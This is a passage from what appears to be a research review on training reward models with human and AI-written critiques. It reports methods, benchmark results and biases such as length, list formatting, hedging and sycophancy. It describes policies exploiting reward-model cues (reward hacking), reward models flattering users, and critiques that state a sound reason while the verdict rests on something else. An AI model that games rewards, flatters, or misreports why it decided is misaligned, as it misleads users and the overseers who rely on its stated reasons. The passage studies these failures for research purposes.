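RRM-32B had much higher rates of spurious correctness than Qwen3-14B, at 37 to 62 percent on the three benchmarks compared with 20 to 40 percent. The researchers think the policy learned to exploit the cues behind these verdicts. That is plausible, but the two reward models come from different developers and differ in size and training, so flawed reasoning may not be the only cause. The researchers also did not identify the cues.

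They then compared benchmark results with policy performance across all their reward models. Accuracy correlated with policy performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and matching reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models with listed policy scores, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking reasons still adds useful information, but accuracy is a better predictor than the original figures suggest.

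### Rubrics learned from human critiques

A single bonus says little about what was wrong with a critique. EnGRICH, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces the overall comparison with a rubric, which is a short list of points that a good critique of these two answers should make. An example would be "Response B miscalculates the total." The method works as follows:

1. The AI model Qwen3.7-Max turns each of 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3 into a rubric.
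2. A rubric generator learns to write such rubrics from the question and the two answers, without seeing the human critique or the label.
3. A verifier learns to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique.
4. The reward model trains on these 12,000 comparisons and on 48,000 others that have only labels. The generator writes the rubrics for both.
5. The generator continues to train as well. On the 48,000 comparisons, it earns more when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones.

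If a critique matches m points, misses u and gets e wrong, its score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A wrong claim therefore lowers q more than an omission does. If two points match, one is missing and one is wrong, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. The reward is 1 + 0.5q for a correct verdict, about 1.29 here, and 0 for a wrong verdict in the right format.

The rubric is also used when all eight attempts reach the wrong verdict. The reward model is given one of its failed critiques with the verifier's marks, but not which answer was right, and generates a new attempt. If the new verdict is correct, the new attempt replaces the failed one in training.

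The first 12,000 rubrics consist of points that an AI extracted from reasons written by people. An AI generator wrote the rubrics for the other 48,000 comparisons and was corrected only against the labels. Human reasons still influence these rubrics through the generator's earlier training, but a systematic bias in the labels would also influence them.

Li and colleagues trained two models with each of several methods and averaged their accuracy across seven benchmarks:

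| Training method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict-only reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Plain imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the human critiques and choices word by word, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.3 to 46.2 percent. This resembles the earlier result that small classifiers lost accuracy when they had to write explanations. The larger model improved, but by less than it did with verdict-only training, which used five times as many comparisons.

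RM-NLHF performed about the same as verdict-only training here, although it had a clear advantage in its developers' own tests. Li and colleagues used fewer human critiques than the developers did and updated only a small set of added parameters, which might explain the weaker result. They also had an interest in showing that their method was better. The benefit of a simple bonus for matching human critiques is not yet well established.

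EnGRICH's gain depended on more than the human critiques. When Li and colleagues stopped training the rubric generator after it had learned from human critiques, the larger reward model averaged 66.7 percent, slightly less than with verdict-only training. Removing the bonus but keeping the second attempts lowered the score by about two points. Even with the full method, 17 percent of the larger model's correct verdicts and 28 percent of the smaller one's had flawed critiques.

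The researchers then trained policies against the larger reward models for 100 steps. The table compares these policies on following verifiable instructions (IFEval), general answers with an adjustment for length (AlpacaEval 2) and creative writing (part of Arena-Hard).

| Reward model used | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
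| Verdict-only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH outperformed verdict-only training by 2.2 to 3.4 points. These are modest gains from short training runs, and the researchers report only one result for each reward model, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Length and sycophancy in these studies

The four methods differ in who wrote the reasons and in how much their results reveal about length.

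| Method | Source of the reasons | Evidence on length | Test of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques as input | AI | None | No |
| RM-NLHF | People, with an AI predicting the bonus elsewhere | Length of the policy's answers | No |
| R-Align | AI, partly from human reviews | None | No |
| EnGRICH | People for 12,000 comparisons and AI for 48,000 | Length-adjusted comparison of policies | No |

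The policy that Wang and colleagues trained with RM-NLHF wrote shorter answers than the one trained with the verdict-only reward model, so the AI judges are unlikely to have preferred its answers for their length. The critiques may have reduced length bias, but a reward model that unfairly penalized useful detail would also lead the policy to write shorter answers. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have had to pad some answers, add useful content to others, and compare the rewards.

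Even if their reward model preferred longer answers, the policies would have shown little length bias, because Lai and colleagues gave the lowest reward during policy training to any answer much longer than a reference answer. The limit was 60 percent above the reference length for short references and fell to 40 percent for long ones.

Li and colleagues came closest to a direct test. One benchmark they used, RM-Bench, has concise, detailed plain-text and detailed formatted versions of each correct and incorrect answer. They tested all nine pairings. A reward model with length bias should do worst when the correct answer is concise and the incorrect one is detailed. But they reported only an average, which was 75.1 percent for the smaller EnGRICH model and 73.8 percent with verdict-only training. The gain could come from any of the pairings, including those in which the correct answer is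 longer.

For sycophancy, the reward rules themselves raise a difficulty. RM-NLHF, R-Align and EnGRICH all give no credit for a critique when the verdict disagrees with the label. Suppose the annotator preferred an answer that agrees with the ten-percent myth about the brain. Under RM-NLHF, the reward model could respond in three ways:

- It could explain that the claim is false and choose the correction, for a reward of 0.
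- It could choose the agreeable answer for a reason the annotator didn't give, for a reward of 1.
- It could choose the agreeable answer and repeat the annotator's reason, for a reward of 1 + λ.

Wang and colleagues rewarded a critique only if it led to a verdict that matched the annotator's label, so when the label was wrong, the most truthful critique got the least reward. They had good grounds for this rule, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques in their data. When they also rewarded critiques that led to wrong verdicts, average accuracy fell from 63.4 to 62.8 percent. But that measure treats the labels as correct, so it would mark a reward model wrong for overruling a sycophantic annotator.

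### Whether a critique shows what drove the verdict

All three generative methods compare the model's critique with a reference. A match is evidence that the stated reason is a good one, but it doesn't prove that the model chose the answer for that reason. Wang and colleagues write the probability of a critique and verdict as a product:

P(critique, verdict) = P(critique | question, answers) × P(verdict | question, answers, critique)

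In the second factor, the verdict depends on both the answers and the critique. A reward model could therefore favour the longer answer directly and write a critique to suit that choice, even though the critique comes first. These studies measured whether critiques were correct, but not whether they were faithful, meaning that they accurately report what led to the verdict.

A reward model might state the annotator's reason while relying on the answer's length, and the studies would count its critique as sound. If it faithfully reported that it chose an answer for its bullet points, they would count the critique as flawed. A low rate of spurious correctness can therefore mean either that the model relies on better reasons or that it has become better at writing them down.

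Specific reference critiques make the second possibility less likely. The phrase "more accurate" could appear in almost any critique, but to match a human critique that identifies a particular false date, the reward model usually has to detect the error. Information about the error is then at least available when the model chooses between answers.

There is also some evidence that training on reasons changed the verdicts. In the policy experiments of Lai and colleagues, the reward depended only on the length limit and on whether the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer, so the content of the critique had no direct effect. If the R-Align policies' higher scores weren't due to chance, the R-Align reward models must have reached different verdicts on the policies' answers. The same applies to the best-of-8 results of Wang and colleagues, because better-written critiques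 alone could not have selected better programs.

A researcher could test faithfulness more directly by changing the text. To test for length bias, they could pad the losing answer without adding content. If the verdict flips and the new critique cites the padded answer's accuracy, the critique gives the wrong reason for the change. To test for sycophancy, they could add the user's opinion to the question and see whether the verdict changes with no mention of that opinion in the critique. A third test would replace the critique with one that argues for the other answer, then have the model give a verdict. If the verdict rarely changed, the critique would have had little influence on it.

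## Which reward-model shortcuts explanations could correct

The critique-training studies reported average accuracy, which doesn't show which shortcuts the critiques corrected. The three objections suggest four questions for predicting this:

1. Is the feature irrelevant to quality, or only insufficient for it?
2. Does the explainer know the right reason and state it?
3. Can someone check that reason against the answer or the world?
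4. Does the repair hold when a developer optimizes a policy against the reward model?

The table applies these questions to seven shortcuts. "Tested" means researchers trained a reward model with written reasons and measured the shortcut. "Inferred" means the verdict is based on related evidence. Every entry in the optimization column is inferred.

| Shortcut | Irrelevant or insufficient? | Does the explainer know and state the reason? | Can someone check it? | Would the repair hold under optimization? | Can explanations correct it? |
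|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of an option in a list | Irrelevant | Yes | Yes, by reordering | Probably | Yes (inferred) |
| List formatting | Insufficient | Usually | Partly, by asking readers | Doubtful: a policy can switch to bold text | Partly (tested with AI-written reasons) |
| Padding | Mostly irrelevant | Yes, if specific | Yes, against the answer | Uncertain: padding takes many forms | Yes (tested with AI-written reasons) |
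| Informative length | Insufficient | Often | Yes, against the question | Uncertain | Probably (inferred) |
| Confident tone | Insufficient | Often not | Yes, by checking facts | Doubtful | Only if the explainer checks facts (inferred) |
| Agreement with a checkable false claim | Insufficient | Not if they share the belief | Yes, against the world | Uncertain | Yes, with independent critics (inferred) |
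| Flattery where no fact settles the matter | Insufficient | Often not | Rarely from one answer | Doubtful | Probably not (inferred) |

### Biases that a simple correction can remove

The same simple correction works on some of these biases and fails on others. For each bias, Fein and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of each kind of answer and took the difference between the averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation h of every answer:

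h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h points along p. If two answers' representations differ only along p, the correction makes them identical, so they get the same score. The method needs no retraining, but it applies the same correction to every question, so it suits biases that work the same way across questions.

Length was such a bias. On the lengthened mathematics solutions, the correction raised accuracy from 56.2 to 75.5 percent for the recent reward model that had penalized length most. It lowered the older model's accuracy from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, which was close to its accuracy on short solutions.

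Another shortcut was to penalize hedging. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the correction, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

Removing the position direction had mixed results. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among four places in a multiple-choice question and measured how much accuracy varied. On school mathematics, the removal cut the standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the older model and from 10.8 to 7.9 for a recent one, but left it at about 7.6 for another. Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

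The correction failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates answers agreeing with a user's suggestion from answers disagreeing with it. They then measured two rates:

- Wrong agreement is how often a user's false suggestion led the reward model astray on a question it had otherwise got right.
- Helpful agreement is how often a user's correct suggestion led it to the right answer on a question it had otherwise got wrong.

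Wrong agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, and helpful agreement fell in all 17. For one recent model on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, wrong agreement fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent and helpful agreement from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. The model had become less responsive to users in general and no better at detecting when they were right.

This is expected because the direction the researchers removed captures whether an answer agrees with the user, but not whether the user is correct. They also trained a simple classifier on the reward models' internal representations to distinguish wrong from helpful agreement. Its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corresponding scores for length, hedging and position reached 1.00.

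An explanation such as "brain scans show activity throughout the brain" could succeed where this correction failed, because it gives the reason this particular agreement is wrong. But the reward model also has to evaluate claims that no annotator has explained, which requires relevant knowledge or a tendency to check them.

### Position, formatting and padding

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers can't affect it. The position bias that Fein and colleagues measured concerns the order of the options in the user's question. A generative reward model reads both answers together, so it could also favour whichever comes first. A reason such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is equally good whatever the order of the options or answers, so explanations should help with both biases about as much as they helped classifiers with irrelevant cues.

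List formatting is harder to classify because readers often want lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind four reward models. When only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The reward models chose the list 89.5 percent of the time on pairs written to differ mainly in list formatting. Yet the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in only about 15 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the five features studied.

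"The steps are easier to follow as a list" can be a good reason for preferring a response. But to correct a reward model that overvalues lists, the explanation also has to say when a list is unsuitable, for example in a reply to someone who is upset.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, tested whether written rationales protect against planted preferences for a format and for verbose answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote several judgments of each comparison, each with a rationale and verdict. Training then favoured the judgments whose verdict matched the annotator's choice. The researchers planted the preferences in a growing share of the training data and compared this model with one trained the same way without rationales.

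The version with rationales was more resistant once the contaminated share passed about 20 percent for format and 33 percent for verbosity. The paper suggests that the bias affects the labels more than the wording of the rationales, so learning to write rationales dilutes it. This is the most direct evidence for the two tested verdicts in the table. But the model wrote its own rationales, so the experiment doesn't show that annotators' rationales would work as well.

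Explanations might work better for padding, because anyone can check a marked repetition by reading the answer. The main doubt is that a policy optimized against the reward model might add loosely related facts once repetition stops raising its reward, and these are harder to identify as padding.

### Informative length and confident tone

An annotator can usually say which details were useful if the question makes clear what the user needs. For a broad request such as "Tell me about Rome", two careful annotators may disagree about how much detail is enough, and their explanations would give the reward model conflicting training signals.

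Confidence is also appropriate in some answers and not in others. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to do the task should rank answers in this order:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

Reward models often ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. On school mathematics questions, one recent model preferred the hedged wrong answer only 0.7 percent of the time before the correction and 60.2 percent afterward.

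A second test shows that treating confidence as irrelevant can do harm. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured how strongly the chosen confidence level correlated with whether the model could answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The second model's preferences had apparently contained useful information about its own reliability.

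An explanation can connect a response's tone to the facts, as in "Response 1 is right to hedge, because historians dispute the date." But it is hard to find people who will write such explanations. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so their explanations might well praise an answer for being clear and authoritative. Optimization adds another risk, since a length penalty in one experiment made a policy's answers more confident and less accurate.

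### Sycophancy created by inserting a phrase

Several studies planted sycophancy in the training data and then reported large reductions in it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used questions in which the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80 percent of cases and to the rejected answer in the other 20 percent. A reward model that detected only this phrase would learn to score answers containing it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher.

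Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the distribution of rewards differs between answers with and without the phrase. One version compares all answers together, and a conditional version compares preferred and rejected answers separately. The researchers trained a policy against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test question. The table shows how often all 50 contained the phrase.

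| Reward model | Questions with the phrase in all 50 answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Penalty across all answers | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

This is a substantial reduction, and it held when a policy was trained on the reward. But the suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment measured how often the policy used a stock phrase that an honest assistant could reasonably have used too.

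In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) included users with false opinions. In the training data, they added the phrase to 80 percent of the preferred answers when the user was right, and to 20 percent of the rejected answers when the user was wrong. In the test data, they weakened the link between the phrase and correctness. Their method tries to isolate the part of an answer's representation that is independent of the phrase, and trains the reward model only on that part. Its lowest accuracy across the tests was 63 percent, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary reward model, 54 percent for the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, and 49 percent for random scores.

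In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) inserted the same phrase into comparisons from HelpSteer3 and penalized a reward model for retaining information about which answer contained it. In the most heavily contaminated setting, 80 percent of the data included the phrase, which appeared in the preferred answer 70 percent of the time. Adding the phrase to the rejected answers in the test set reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4 to 79.7 percent. With the penalty, accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 86.2 percent.

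In all three experiments, the preferred answer was fixed before the phrase went in. Deleting the phrase would leave the correct label unchanged, so the phrase is an irrelevant feature, like the grey square in the digit images. With a sycophantic annotator, the agreement itself causes the choice, and removing it could change which answer the annotator prefers:

- Inserted phrase: label → phrase
- Sycophantic annotator: agreement → label

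The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* includes an arrow from the unwanted feature to the label, to represent biased annotators. In the sycophancy experiment, the arrow runs from the label to the feature instead. The experiment's success shows that a reward model can be made to rely less on a known, irrelevant phrase, which the classifier experiments already gave reason to expect. It provides little evidence about a preference that annotators really hold.

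Ng and colleagues also prove a result that explains the difference. When nobody has identified the unwanted feature but several annotators' scores are available, a method can, under certain assumptions, recover the factors on which all the annotators rely. If one annotator rewards accuracy, agreement and length, and another rewards accuracy, agreement and lists, the method recovers accuracy and agreement but leaves out length and lists, because only one annotator rewards each. Ng and colleagues note that an unwanted factor shared by every annotator would look the same as a legitimate one.

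If the annotators who gave the preference labels all describe agreement as "helpful", their explanations won't distinguish agreement from helpfulness. A fact-checker's critique can add information that doesn't come from the annotators' shared preference.

### Agreement with a false claim

Explanations have the best chance of correcting sycophancy when it involves agreeing with a user's false factual claim. Someone with a reliable source can show that the claim is wrong and write down the evidence for another person to check. The annotator who made the original choice may share the user's mistake, so the verdict in the table depends on independent critics.

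When the annotator chose the agreeable answer, the developer also has to correct the label, so that training doesn't penalize a truthful critique. The examples should include users who are right, because a reward model trained only on corrections of false claims could learn the opposite shortcut and reward disagreement. Pairing each false claim with a true one on the same subject would prevent the model from identifying the better answer by agreement alone.

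### Flattery where no fact settles the matter

Nobody can look up how favourable an answer should be when a user shares a poem or asks for support after a quarrel. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on 100 questions expressing opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, so there was little excess agreement to correct if average human preference is the standard.

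AI-written explanations could make sycophancy worse. The AI judges in the same study chose the agreeable answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A developer who used such judges as critics might introduce a bias toward flattery that the human labels didn't have.

Annotators can also rarely tell from a single answer whether it is flattery. Praise for a poem may be sincere, and an annotator who reads one conversation can't tell what the assistant would have said to a user who disliked the poem. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Constitutions to Control* by comparing answers. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into a list of 329 behaviours and defined the reward as a weighted sum of scores for the behaviours relevant to their experiments. To score sycophancy, an AI grader compares the answer with new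 answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion.

The researchers first fitted the weights to rankings by AI models that were following the principles. The principles discourage sycophancy, but its weight was positive when fitted to rankings from Google's Gemma 3. It was near zero for a Qwen model and negative for an open model from OpenAI. Because each behaviour has its own weight, the researchers could see that the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, and they replaced that reward with a penalty.

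They then used the modified reward to select answers for further training and asked the trained models to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. A larger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The effect extended from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which the training had excluded. Some difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes. The researchers selected from a fixed set of answers, so they did not test whether a policy under continued reinforcement learning would learn forms of flattery that the grader misses.

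This method detects assessments that change to suit the user, but it can't establish how much encouragement a beginner's poem deserves. An annotator's explanation can't establish that either unless the developer has first chosen a standard.

### Cheaper remedies

Since explanations can double the time an annotator needs, they are worth the cost only if they supply something that a cheaper remedy can't.

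| Shortcut | Cheaper remedy | What explanations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Reorder the options or answers | Very little |
| List formatting | Pairs with the same content in both formats | When a list suits the question |
| Padding | Pairs that mark the padded version as worse | Little, except for unusual kinds of padding |
| Informative length | A length penalty | Which details are useful |
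| Confident tone | Removal of a hedging direction | Whether the confidence is justified |
| Agreement with a false claim | Raters with time and reliable sources | The evidence against the claim |
| Flattery | A penalty when assessments follow the user's opinion | Little without an agreed standard |

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model exaggerate a feature in an answer, marked the exaggerated version as worse, and trained reward models further on these pairs. Across the five features, the models' average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. The method is inexpensive but only partly corrects the problem, and it could make the models penalize lists too heavily if readers often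 prefer them.

Discarding biased comparisons can do more harm than removing information about the biased feature. Li and colleagues tested both approaches after planting a preference for lists. Their ordinary reward model preferred the list version 92.5 percent of the time. Filtering out the biased examples reduced this to 52.5 percent, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points on each of the four parts of a general benchmark. Their own method, which removes the information, reduced the preference to 52.0 percent and improved accuracy on three of the four parts.

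The same study tested a penalty of 0.001 points per token during policy training. The penalty lowered one starting policy's average score on nine benchmarks from 62.8 to 61.4, while the researchers' own correction raised it to 66.2. For another starting policy, the penalty raised the average slightly, from 55.7 to 56.5. A flat penalty can't distinguish useful detail from padding, so explanations could be worth collecting when the extra length is informative.

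For false claims, the natural alternative is to use different raters. Most of the work is finding the evidence, and once a rater has found it, writing it down takes little extra time.

### An experiment for the doubtful verdicts

An experiment on informative length, confident tone and false claims could start with several thousand factual questions. In some versions the user would state the correct answer, in others a false answer, and in the rest no opinion. The answers being compared would vary independently in whether they agree with the user, whether they hedge, and whether they are concise, padded or extended with useful detail. Ordinary annotators would choose between them and explain their choices. Fact-checkers would also choose between them, without seeing the annotators' choices, and write critiques.

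Researchers would then train six reward models from the same language model:

1. On the annotators' labels.
2. On the annotators' labels and reasons.
3. On the fact-checkers' labels.
4. On the fact-checkers' labels and critiques.
5. On the fact-checkers' labels, with critiques shuffled among the comparisons.
6. On the annotators' labels plus constructed pairs that target each shortcut.

All six should be generative models that write some text before the verdict, so that a difference in format can't explain the results. The test questions should cover subjects absent from the training data.

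For sycophancy, the main measure would be

agreement rate when the user is right − agreement rate when the user is wrong

A perfect reward model scores 1, and a model that always or never favours agreement scores 0, so a general reduction in agreement wouldn't count as success. For length, researchers would measure how much padding and useful detail each change the probability that the reward model chooses an answer. For tone, they would check whether hedging helps wrong answers even when those answers still lose to correct ones.

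If the model with the fact-checkers' critiques does better than the one with only their labels, the critiques helped. If the two perform equally well, better raters are enough without critiques. A gain that remains after the critiques are shuffled doesn't depend on their content. The annotators' own reasons have strengthened the bias if they make the reward model more sycophantic than the annotators' labels alone do.

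The researchers would next use each reward model to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers, and to train policies by reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting policies, since a repair can work for one and fail for another. It also recommends reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

Flattery needs a separate test because there is no correct answer to check the response against. Researchers could show each reward model a favourable and a critical assessment of the same poem, first with a user who likes the poem and then with one who dislikes it. If the higher-scoring assessment changes with the user's opinion, the model is still rewarding flattery, whatever explanation it generates.
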